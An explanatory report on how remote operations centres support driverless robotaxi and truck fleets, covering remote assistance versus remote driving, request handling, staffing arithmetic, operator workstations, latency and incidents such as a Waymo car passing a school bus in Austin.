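# Staffing and workload in remote operations centres for autonomous vehicle fleets

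## What a remote operations centre does

A remote operations centre is a workplace from which people support a fleet of self-driving vehicles. Some vehicles are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers around a city with nobody at the wheel, and others are trucks that haul freight between depots, mostly on motorways. Nobody in the centre steers the vehicles during a normal trip. Staff step in when a vehicle gets stuck, after a crash, or when a rider, police officer or fire crew needs to talk to someone. Companies call these people agents, specialists or tacticians, but this report calls them all operators.

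Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and wanted 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Ramirez, in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, a Reuters item that relies on unnamed people familiar with the plans. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses firmer data from California's utilities commission, which regulates robotaxis there, and counts 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September, or roughly 357,000 a week. Nearly half the miles carried no passenger, and empty cars can get stuck too. Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026 in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, five of the 15 American cities where it operates, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*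 (2026), which takes the figure from Waymo's quarterly report.

### When the vehicle cannot continue

Most of the field takes its vocabulary from SAE International, an engineering association that publishes technical standards. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, controlling speed, detecting and recognising what is on the road, responding to it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination and departure time, so a person who sends a car to a pick-up point is not driving it.

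J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person has to be ready to take over when the system issues an alert. At Level 4 the system also has to deal with its own failures without relying on anyone to intervene. It drives only within its operational design domain, the conditions its engineers built it for, such as particular streets, speeds and weather. Level 5 has no such limits. Driverless fleets operate at Level 4.

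If a computer fails, or the vehicle is about to leave its domain, a Level 4 system has to bring the vehicle into a minimal risk condition. J3016 describes this as a stable, stopped condition that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may pull onto the shoulder, switch on its hazard lights and park. The standard also permits it to stop in its lane.

Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, point out that such a stop does not always reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven vehicle that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that, on their assumptions, straight-line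 braking was unsafe. A stopped vehicle can also block a tram, a fire engine or a street full of cars, so how quickly somebody gets it moving again affects more people than the rider.

The vehicle can often resume by itself once the obstacle has gone. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, concentrate on the cases where it cannot, which they call "stranded vehicle" situations. Roadworks and crash scenes are the worst of these. Temporary markings replace the painted ones, a worker with a hand-held sign overrules the traffic light, and no two sites look alike, so engineers cannot prepare the software for every variant. A person who looks at the scene can usually tell what to do. Without remote help, that person would have to travel to the vehicle, and AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* gives avoiding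 that cost and delay as a main reason for having remote help.

Some of the need for remote staff has nothing to do with driving ability. Staff at a truck weigh station may want to give instructions, and a police officer at a crash will have questions. Hans and Walter expect better software to reduce the number of stranded vehicles, but someone would still have to handle these conversations.

### Assistance, driving and monitoring

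The ways people in a centre can help a vehicle differ in who does the driving. J3016 defines remote assistance as the "event-driven" provision of information or advice, by a person at a distance, to a driverless vehicle that has met a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The automated driving system still does all the driving. In one of the standard's examples, a car stops because an object in its lane looks too big to drive over. An operator sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed.

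In remote driving, a person performs part or all of the driving task (steering, braking, accelerating and changing gear) in real time and can overrule the automated driving system.

J3016 has no entry for remote monitoring. It defines only monitoring in general, as the real-time sensing and processing of data used to operate a vehicle or support its operation. Hans and Walter define remote monitoring as an operator observing a vehicle's driving in real time, with no means of taking over any of it. The operator watches to notice when a vehicle needs help.

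J3016 left room for confusion between remote assistance and remote driving, so the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group under SAE's umbrella, published a best practice in November 2023 to clarify the difference. AVSC (2023) describes remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations without direct control of the vehicle, and calls the circumstances that prompt it "triggers". It treats assistance as separate from remote driving, dispatching, monitoring and customer support, even where one person does several of these jobs. In August 2026 the consortium added a companion document on training and human factors (AVSC, 2026).

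### One blocked lane, three ways

In *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), an SAE International interview, Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind J3016, explained the difference with an example. A driverless car comes up behind a double-parked vehicle, such as a delivery van, and can't pass without crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. It stops and sends the centre a request for help.

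With remote driving, an operator watches the car's camera feeds and steers it round the van, for instance with a joystick that controls the steering and brakes over a wireless link. Until the car is back in its own lane, the operator is its driver and has to spot the oncoming cyclist.

With remote assistance, an operator looks at the same pictures, concludes that the van is not about to move, and instructs the car to pass it. The car computes its own path and speed, waits for a gap, and brakes if somebody steps out from behind the van.

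An operator who is already monitoring the car sees it stop behind the van, perhaps before any request arrives. The operator still has to advise the car, drive it remotely, or send somebody out to get it moving.

Wendling added that a car that depends on remote driving in this situation counts as Level 3, while one that needs only instructions counts as Level 4. J3016 is slightly less strict. One of its examples is a Level 4 delivery vehicle that parks itself after a failure, after which a remote driver brings it back to its yard. The level depends on whether the vehicle relies on a person to reach safety.

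Which method suits a fleet better is debatable. Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, chose assistance. Hans and Walter prefer remote driving for roadworks and crash scenes because an operator can take over while the vehicle is still moving, whereas they say assistance begins only after it has stopped. They analyse road situations on paper and report no trials, and Hans works for Vay, a Berlin company that sells remote driving. They acknowledge that remote driving needs a much better connection.

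A harder disagreement is whether remote assistance affects safety. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who writes on automated vehicle safety, told AutoVision News that under the 2023 best practice the vehicle keeps full responsibility for safe operation. On this view, frequent requests are a cost problem, and the danger is a vehicle that fails to request help when it should.

Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, accept the division of labour but identify a problem with it. If the car has detected an object ahead and the operator tells it that the area is clear, the car may ignore the object and drive where its own processing would not have taken it. Its collision avoidance may then no longer be reliable, so Shi and colleagues require the operator to watch continuously until the car is back within its design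 conditions. If they are right, an instruction that takes a second to send can occupy an operator for the whole manoeuvre.

### The same words for different things

Shi and colleagues, who come from German research institutes, universities and suppliers, wrote their paper because people in these fields kept misunderstanding one another. They found the same terms used for different tasks and different terms used for the same task. For example, one document submitted to a United Nations road-safety forum uses "remote management" for driving, monitoring and assistance, while a 2022 survey uses it for everything except driving.

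One proposal distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving by what the vehicle does with the operator's input, whatever equipment the operator uses. Driving software senses the surroundings, plans a path and a speed, and then acts on the steering, throttle and brakes. The operator is assisting if the input enters at the sensing or planning stage, and driving if it goes straight to the controls. Telling the car that a van is parked, or drawing a path round it, is therefore assistance. Even an operator with a steering wheel may only be assisting, because software could treat a turn of the wheel as a hint about which way to go and leave the actual steering to the car.

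They also treat monitoring as part of assisting or driving rather than as a separate activity, because people monitor well only when they know what they are looking for. They let an operator who notices a problem unprompted give "proactive" assistance, whereas J3016 describes assistance only for situations that the driving system cannot manage.

Official definitions also differ. In Britain, BSI (2023) includes advice to the vehicle's occupants and other road users in remote assistance, while Australia's National Transport Commission puts help for passengers under remote monitoring. Under J3016, a remote driver can be standing beside the car with a key fob or sitting in its back seat, but the British definition requires the person to be beyond line of sight. A draft text in the United Nations working group on automated driving stated that members had not agreed on definitions. GlobalAutoRegs'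 *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to replace that passage with a note that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" have the same meaning in the regulation.

Companies use the term "remote assistance" differently. Waymo's Remote Assistance includes a team that deals with emergency services after a collision, which goes beyond advising a vehicle. A company's statement about its "remote assistance" staff may therefore cover people whom another company would leave out.

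### The jobs in a centre

J3016 groups the work of running driverless vehicles under "fleet operations", which covers checking that vehicles are ready, placing them in service, authorising trips, managing emergencies, answering customers, dealing with the police, and repairs. The 2023 best practice, as reproduced in KPMG (2024), divides the remote part of this work into tasks for vehicles (driving, monitoring, dispatching and assistance) and tasks for people (customer support, dealings with authorities and support for other road users).

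The work in a centre divides into about five jobs. Assistance operators answer the vehicles' requests. Incident responders take over after a crash, or when police or firefighters are on the scene. At Waymo this is the job of the Event Response Team, which works only from the United States and holds a separate certification, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Rider support talks to passengers about problems such as a door that will not close or a drop-off in the wrong place. Fleet dispatch puts vehicles into service and decides where they go. Supervisors run the shift, a job that neither SAE's list nor the consortium's mentions. They move people between queues and make the decisions that an operator should not make alone.

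At a small company, one person may do several of these jobs, while a large company may spread them across different countries. This report focuses on assistance and incident response, and covers rider support, dispatch and shift supervision where they take up the same people's time.

### Answering requests and keeping watch

The number of people a centre needs depends above all on whether its operators wait for requests or continuously watch for problems. J3016 illustrates the difference with the example of a person who notices a ringing telephone or a fire alarm without having been monitoring it.

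Waymo wrote in February 2026 that its remote operators respond to specific requests and do not continuously monitor any vehicle or set of vehicles, and that the driving system can use or reject their advice. The company said it had about 70 operators on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles.

Suppose a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 vehicles on the road sends 200 requests an hour, and each request takes an operator three minutes to deal with, which is its handling time. That makes 600 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep ten operators busy on average. Queueing theorists call this figure the offered load. The centre needs more than ten operators because requests arrive in bunches. With 14 on duty, each spends about 71 per cent of the shift handling requests, a share known as occupancy.

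Now suppose the operators monitor the vehicles continuously, and one person can follow ten at an acceptable standard, a number robotics researchers call fan-out. The same 1,000 vehicles then need 100 people on duty regardless of the number of requests, whereas halving the requests would halve the work of a centre that only answers them.

The published measure, vehicles per operator, hides the difference unless its source explains what it counts. The 14 operators in the example cover 71 vehicles each if one counts only the vehicles on the road. If the company owns another 500 that are charging or parked, it can also claim 107 per operator.

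The work also differs for the operator. An operator who responds to requests has not been watching the street when each one arrives, and must first grasp what is around the vehicle, what it means and what will happen next. Psychologists call this knowledge situation awareness. An operator who has been watching all along already has some of it, but may have spent hours in which nothing happened. Mental workload, the share of a person's attention and thinking capacity that a task takes up, can therefore be too high or too low.

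In practice the two ways of working overlap. An operator who has just sent a car round a van may keep watching until it is past, and must sometimes do so if Shi and colleagues are right. This lengthens the handling time. A centre with no continuous monitoring cannot catch the failure that worried Koopman, in which a vehicle is in difficulty but sends no request. Its staff will learn of the problem from a rider, a passer-by or the police.

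## How a request for help is handled

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven companies that run or test driverless vehicles. All seven had replied by the end of March, and his office published the replies in one file. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from a maker of driverless trucks, comes first. The others are from May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, gave the fullest account of what happens between a car's call for help and a person's reply. The replies are the companies' own descriptions of themselves to a critic, and several companies, including Waymo, withheld their internal manuals and incident logs.

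### From trigger to reply

A request starts in the vehicle's software. McNamara wrote in Waymo's letter that the driving system contacts an operator when it meets an ambiguous situation in which more context might help, even if it could confidently proceed alone. Some requests are unrelated to driving, such as checking whether anyone is still in the car or whether it needs cleaning. A suspected collision also triggers an alert, which an operator confirms. At Tesla, a rider can start a request too, and the operator then talks to the rider over two-way audio.

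A trigger like this works only when the software detects its own uncertainty, so it may fail when the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reported that three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway on 5 November 2026, and that the state banned the company's robotaxis from its freeways the following week. Waymo then recalled its software because a car may, in unusual circumstances, enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times, 2026). Neither account mentions whether the cars requested help.

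A vehicle's behaviour while it waits depends on where it is. Waymo's driving system stays in control and keeps making decisions with the information it has. Motional's robotaxis have usually stopped, or are moving very slowly, by the time an operator gets involved. A truck on a motorway can't wait in its lane for long, so Aurora requires that a missing reply not affect safety. If nobody answers, Interiano wrote, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

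McNamara wrote that Waymo's software resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an operator replies. The software may have worked out the scene from a few more seconds of sensor data, or an obstacle such as a delivery van may have moved away, but he did not distinguish between these cases. He also did not explain how much staff time these requests use. An operator who has begun to study the scene has used some time even if the car then moves off. Outsiders can't estimate the total time because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their operators intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies.

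Waymo sends requests to a common pool of operators, none of whom has their own car or district. Software assigns each request to someone who is free and certified for that type of task. Operators who log out for a break leave the pool until they reconnect. Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests, but they can connect to a car only when the software assigns them one.

Pooling lets any free person take the next request, but certification limits which requests each person can take. Waymo has roughly 70 people on duty but reserves the most complex tasks for its Event Response Team.

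McNamara wrote that the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the time an operator takes to look at the scene and respond. Markey had also asked for worst-case times, but Waymo gave none. The average could be a few seconds even if a small number of cars waited for minutes.

### The answer and the check

Requests differ in how much work they require from the operator. The simplest are yes-or-no factual questions. Motional's cars send a description of the situation and a proposed plan, which the operator can approve or replace. If a pick-up area is blocked, for example, the operator might suggest two consecutive lane changes to reach the outer lane. At Waymo, too, the harder tasks include suggesting a path round an obstacle.

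The driving system then checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect at that moment. In an example from a video Waymo released in 2024, an operator proposed a route, but the car held back because its software had detected a cyclist about to enter that path. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make space, the operator proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, wrote that its system can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Waymo says it tests this checking in every software release.

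A Waymo operator returns to the pool after giving the advice. The whole interaction typically lasts seconds, too short for the continuous watching that Shi and colleagues want when an operator has told a car that the way is clear.

All the companies keep records of these sessions. Aurora starts recording when an operator opens the assistance software and links the recording to that person's user identity. May Mobility writes each proposal into the vehicle's own log and records operators' screens, but once the session ends it does not keep the raw data streamed from the vehicle. Tesla audits a selection of sessions every week. Companies use the records to investigate crashes, appraise staff (Waymo measures correctness and handling time) and improve the software. Motional trains its software on plans that its operators have reviewed, combined with data from the car, so that later versions will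 need to ask for help less often.

### What each company lets its operators do

Six of the letters differ mainly in whether an operator can ever move the vehicle directly.

| Company | Ordinary help | Moving the vehicle directly |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answers questions, suggests paths | Incident team can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a high-speed road |
| Zoox | Assesses the scene, suggests a path | No |
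| Aurora | Gives information or advice | No |
| Motional | Approves the car's plan or suggests another; in limited cases directs it to move or stop | No |
| May Mobility | Approves or suggests driving choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | No |
| Tesla | Gives advice, changes the path or destination, nudges the car a short way forwards or backwards, unlocks doors, reboots systems | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |

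Zoox's position is less clear than the table suggests. Its general counsel wrote that the remote team "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet", but also that its staff are not involved until a car sends a request. Nobody at Zoox can steer a car remotely. Nuro, the seventh company, also rules out remote driving and limits its operators to what it calls structured input.

Waymo built its 2 mph tool for a car that has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained member of the Event Response Team can prompt the car to roll forward a short distance at fixed steering angles until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training. Waymo does not count it as remote driving, but it is a borderline case under the test that Shi and colleagues propose, because the person seems to choose the movement and leave the software little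 to plan. The classification depends on whether the driving system can still refuse the prompt or brake for an obstacle, which McNamara did not explain. Waymo currently has less use for the tool because it suspended commercial freeway rides in every market in November, Kelety reported.

Tesla goes further by letting its operators take direct control, but only if every other available action has failed and the driving system grants access. Tesla's letter is inconsistent about whether the car must be stationary before a takeover or can be moving at up to 2 mph. The software checks the connection and the car's systems before it accepts commands, caps the speed at 10 mph, and limits acceleration. Tesla argues that direct control lets an operator move a badly placed car at once, without waiting for a field worker or a police officer to reach it.

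Remote driving has that benefit, but it makes the operator responsible for seeing what is around the car. A late image or a missed pedestrian matters much more at 10 mph, when the car covers about four and a half metres every second, than at 2 mph, which is slower than walking pace. The Markey report criticises Tesla for allowing remote driving at 10 mph while refusing to disclose how often it happens. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether remote driving is a rarely used recovery tool or a routine part of the service.

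### Escalation

Some problems need more than advice. Waymo's most senior operators form its Event Response Team, which responds to collisions, speaks to police and riders, arranges towing, and collects the photographs, police reports and sensor logs that regulators require. Motional keeps supervisors in the room with its operators. If they can't solve a problem remotely, the car stays where it has safely stopped and Motional may send nearby field staff.

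*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a crash that shows part of this process. On 23 January 2026, in Santa Monica, California, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near a school and crossed the road quickly between two vehicles. An empty Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, then stopped in its lane. A Waymo operator in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to move to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. The girl reported minor injuries.

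In its letter to Markey the following month, Waymo wrote that its system is designed to pull over after a collision with or without an operator's confirmation. In Santa Monica the car moved to the kerb after an operator gave it directions. The Board has not established whether the car would have done so without them, or whether it would have been better for it to stay where it was for a while with an injured child nearby.

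Police and fire crews often need a car moved before any field worker can arrive. They have to go through the centre, for instance on a telephone line set aside for emergency services, or take the wheel themselves. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, argue that going through the centre is too slow for people who make decisions in seconds. They describe a driverless car in Austin, Texas, that stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and blocked an ambulance crew until first responders steered it away by hand. Their cases come from news reports and public records, so they show how escalation can fail but not how often it does. Tandon and colleagues also want cars to recognise an officer's gestures and obey spoken instructions, which would remove the centre from many of these exchanges but has its own risks. The Straits Times reported that Waymo's second recall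 in November 2026 followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view.

### How the mix changes

The kinds of request that reach a centre change as the software improves. In 2022 about 90 per cent of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 6 per cent, which the company attributes to its cars getting better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles.

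This is the only such figure in the letters, and it is a share. Motional gave no totals, so it does not show how much the number of interactions changed. Of every 100 interactions in 2022, about ten concerned something other than a static obstacle. If the number of those had stayed constant, the total would have fallen to about 11, whereas if the total had stayed at 100, their number would have grown to 94. According to Markey's office, Motional's cars also typically run with a person on board to supervise, so its experience may not carry over to a driverless service.

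Waymo claims that its requests per mile have fallen "materially" but gives no number. Even if that is right, the workload may not fall at the same rate. Better software is likely to remove the easy requests first, which would raise the average handling time of the rest. A centre that based its staffing only on the falling number of requests would then have too few people.

### The school bus in Austin

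All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. The best available test of that claim is an incident eleven days before the Santa Monica crash. The NTSB's investigation of the incident (HWY26FH007) has so far produced a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop in that situation. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no central barrier. An empty Waymo car came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus from behind.

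A Waymo car sent the centre the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An operator in Novi answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Other cars passed the bus before and after it, making six vehicles in all, and none of them hit anyone.

The Markey report treats the case as evidence against the companies' assurances and raises two possible explanations, that the operator lacked a US driving licence or was looking at out-of-date images. Neither fits the published facts well. The operator was in Michigan, not at one of Waymo's sites in the Philippines. Several cars drove past after the Waymo car stopped and before the operator answered, so a delay of a fraction of a second would not have hidden the stop arms. The Board has not explained why the operator answered "No".

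Waymo could reply that none of this contradicts its literal promise. McNamara wrote that the system refuses *path suggestions* that are unsafe in real-time conditions. The operator in Novi suggested no path and only answered a question, and the car then chose its own way along an apparently clear lane. Zoox made a broader promise that its car would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". If a Zoox car had done what the Waymo car did, Zoox would have broken that promise.

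The software can check one kind of advice more easily than the other. If an operator draws a path through a cyclist, the sensors still detect the cyclist. In Austin the software had asked about the fact it was unsure of, so it had much less to check the answer against. If, for illustration, it put the chance that the signals were active at 80 per cent, and operators got such questions wrong one time in a hundred, a "No" would cut that chance to about 4 per cent (odds of 4 to 1, multiplied by 1/99), and the car would drive on. Waymo has not published how its software weighs an answer, but any system that trusts its operators this much will follow some of their mistakes. It could instead keep the car stopped until the sensors agreed with the operator, but then more cars would wait behind buses whose signals were off.

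The car could still have braked for a child in its path. But stop laws exist because children step out from behind vehicles, and in Santa Monica a Waymo car hit a child who did so, despite braking.

The wrong answer does not explain Waymo's other school bus cases. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, traces earlier violations to the software. From September 2025, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped or was stopping for a bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this fault and had installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. The January car had stopped correctly and requested help, but it then passed the bus.

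Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations known to the regulator happened after the fix, and that on 9 November 2026 it opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix was adequate. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing* (2026) reports that the Board is also investigating another passing in Austin, on 25 March 2026. None of these accounts mentions an operator's part in the later cases, so it is unknown how many began with a wrong answer from the centre.

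In September 2026 the Board's page on the January case was still marked preliminary and gave no probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. Waymo could settle part of the question sooner, because it logs every interaction between an operator and a car and should be able to count how often operators answer wrongly and how often the software acts on those wrong answers.

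## The workstation and the connection

An operator sees the street only through a vehicle's cameras and other sensors, and the pictures arrive with a delay. Desk layout and connection speed both affect how long a request takes and whether the answer is right. Companies show parts of their screens in public, but Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, point out that Motional, Zoox and Cruise (General Motors' former robotaxi company) have not published complete layouts, probably for competitive reasons. Most detailed descriptions therefore come from research prototypes.

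### The assistance desk

*Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), a desk with seven screens. Three monitors along the top show video from the vehicle's cameras. Below them, one monitor shows the vehicle's technical condition, one lists the requests and one shows a map. The seventh screen is a touchscreen in front of the operator.

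Each new request in the list shows the vehicle's identity, position and problem. When the operator clicks "Accept", the workstation displays the latest video, the vehicle's place on the map, technical details and a suggested action. The operator then clears the vehicle to continue, sets waypoints on the road for it to drive through, or picks another route.

Wolf and Diermeyer report that the commercial workstations at Motional, Zoox and Cruise also show a simplified drawing of the road and detected objects beside the video, and that Motional's drawing includes traffic lights. An operator can compare the drawing with the video to see what the software has missed or misread. Zoox's general counsel wrote in a letter to Markey that operators can also hear the sound the car picks up and see its planned next move. Motional's operators have no access to cameras or microphones inside the car, so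 someone else has to handle riders' problems.

A desk that covers several vehicles also needs an overview. *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles used for Last-mile Delivery* (2023) describes a research desk for a delivery vehicle in Hamburg. The operator selects a vehicle in a panel on the left, which summarises the vehicle's sensors, doors, mission and driving mode. The rest of the screen holds the front and rear cameras, the controls, a small map and a list of missions.

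### How much to show

A vehicle can send far more information than an operator can use. Wolf and Diermeyer asked nine teleoperation experts to rate 57 kinds of information as irrelevant (0), nice to have (1) or necessary (2) at every stage of a request. Four rated them for remote assistance and five for remote driving.

For the stage when an operator is helping the vehicle, the assistance group gave full marks to the video, the vehicle's speed, and a display of who is in control and in which mode. They gave zero to the oil level and the mileage, and scored the software's explanations and its confidence in its own judgement below "nice to have". A group of four is too small to settle how useful those two are, and the Austin school bus case is a reason to revisit the question. An operator who had seen the software's estimate of how likely it was that the signals were active might have checked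 again. But operators who see such a number may also accept the software's judgement when it is wrong.

The remote-driving group rated most items slightly higher, by 0.22 points on average. Some of the largest gaps were for the hazard lights and sound from inside the car, whereas the assistance group put more weight on the map and the route.

### The remote-driving desk

According to Hans and Walter, remote driving requires cameras in the vehicle, a stable wireless connection, and a station with a display and controls. The remote-driving studies that Wolf and Diermeyer reviewed mostly used a steering wheel and pedals with an ultra-wide monitor, a pair of monitors, or a head-mounted display.

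Researchers also test driving desks for precise vehicle control, which matters much less at an assistance desk. In *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), 18 people, mostly university students, drove full-size vehicles remotely round a course that imitated a car park. The researchers recorded lap times, collisions, how far the vehicle stopped from a line and from the centre of a parking space, and how far it strayed from a reference path.

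### What user studies have found

The DLR desk developed from a clickable mock-up that Kettwich and colleagues designed in 2021 for driverless shuttle buses. Thirteen control-centre professionals tried the mock-up with recorded video and rated it well for usability and acceptance.

Schrank and colleagues then tested the later version in a driving simulation. Of 41 participants, 34 produced complete data. They were 23 to 31 years old and had the kind of technical qualifications that German law requires for this job. Each dealt with three problems: a puddle whose reflections confused the vehicle, a parked vehicle blocking the lane, and a closed road. They solved each problem once on its own, once during an easier memory task and once during a harder one.

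Without a memory task, participants took between six and eight seconds on average to accept a request. They then needed 33 seconds to clear the vehicle to drive through the puddle, 46 seconds to choose a new route and 51 seconds to set a path round the parked vehicle. Handling took longest during the harder memory task, when participants also rated their situation awareness lower. They gave the desk a usability score of 76 out of 100, between "good" and "excellent" on a common interpretation of the scale.

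These times are much longer than the "seconds" that Waymo reports for a typical interaction. Participants had only a short introduction to the desk, whereas Waymo's operators use theirs all day, and some of Waymo's requests are simple yes-or-no questions. The difference affects staffing because, for the same number of requests, a centre that needs 50 seconds for each keeps five times as many people busy as one that needs ten.

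The researchers timed participants and asked them how well they understood each scene, but did not report how often participants made wrong decisions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about wrong answers like the one in Austin.

Wolf and Diermeyer ran an online test in which 36 people guided a car through photographs of an American neighbourhood by clicking on the road. One version of the screen always showed all the information, while the other hid some of it when the car was driving itself. With the reduced version, the average time fell from 76.7 to 64.8 seconds and the usability score rose from 68.5 to 76.6. Practice could explain much of the gain in speed, because everyone used the full version first and then repeated the same scenario with the reduced one, and the two screens were identical while participants were guiding the car.

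Field tests are rare. Of the eight earlier interface studies in Wolf and Diermeyer's review, only one used a physical vehicle, and it was a miniature. Shi and colleagues cite a more recent exception, a 2025 field study by Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth that produced design recommendations for control-centre displays from the German project Campus FreeCity.

### Where the delay comes from

Latency, the delay between the vehicle and the operator, builds up in steps. A camera captures an image, and a computer in the vehicle compresses it because raw sensor data are too bulky to send. The network carries the image to the centre, where a computer decodes it and a monitor displays it. The operator looks, decides, and clicks or steers. The command travels back through a similar chain, and the vehicle decodes it and acts on it.

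A latency figure is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which of these steps it covers. Waymo's figure covers only the time to transmit information between car and operator. The time to assign the request, study the scene and reply is usually far longer. Companies gave the following figures in letters to Markey or in later correspondence with his office.

| Company | One-way delay | Worst case |
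|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | about 150 ms (median) | Not given |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | about 250 ms (median) | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms to the centre, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not given | Not given |

The companies reported these figures themselves and may not all have measured the same steps. Motional's figures for the two directions probably differ because the car sends video while the operator sends back a short instruction. Waymo also has a faster channel for suspected collisions, with alerts designed to reach an operator in about 100 ms.

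Waymo and Markey's office disagree about how much distance affects latency. McNamara wrote that the length of the network route matters far more than physical distance, and that Waymo's American centres have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replied that the delay from the Philippines is two-thirds longer. Both observations are consistent with the speed of light in fibre-optic cable, about 200 kilometres per millisecond. At that speed, 1,000 miles adds only about 8 ms, too little to show in a rounded figure. The Philippines are roughly 11,000 kilometres from California, which adds at least 55 ms, more than half of the extra 100 ms.

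### Why remote driving needs a faster link

When a pedestrian steps out in front of a remotely driven car, the connection delays both the video reaching the driver and the brake command reaching the car. A delay of 150 ms each way adds 0.3 seconds to the driver's reaction time. In that added time, the car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 mph, the speed at which Tesla caps remote driving, and 4 metres at 30 mph. With 250 ms each way, the distances grow to 2.2 and 6.7 metres. The delay also makes steering harder, because the driver is correcting a position that the car has already left.

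With remote assistance, the car itself brakes for pedestrians, and a quarter-second delay adds little to a request that takes many seconds to handle. The age of the picture still matters for facts the car can't check alone. If a police officer changes a hand signal just as the operator answers, the car may act on the earlier signal.

Markey's office writes that a latency of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. It takes the number from a 2019 conference paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues on latency in teleoperation, but does not say whether it covers one direction or the whole loop. Waymo's American centres would be right at a whole-loop limit and its Philippine centres well beyond it, while both would be below a one-way limit. The number is also a poor general limit because the effect of a delay depends on the car's speed. It applies only to remote driving; for remote assistance,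 Markey's office acknowledges that neither research nor a federal standard has identified a dangerous latency.

The missing figure that matters most is therefore Tesla's, because its operators can drive the car directly.

Remote driving also restricts where a service can run. Hans and Walter argue that its dependence on a stable network can break a service area into "islands" with good coverage. They hypothesise that remote assistance needs less from the network, but they have not measured this.

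### When a site or a connection fails

A power cut or a fire alarm can stop work at a centre, so most of the companies spread their operators over several sites. Waymo has one centre in Arizona, one in Michigan and two in the Philippines. If one centre fails, software reassigns its work to the others, and Waymo can call in more staff. Tesla's team in Palo Alto backs up the one in Austin, and Aurora has operators in both Texas and Pittsburgh. Motional and May Mobility each have a single centre.

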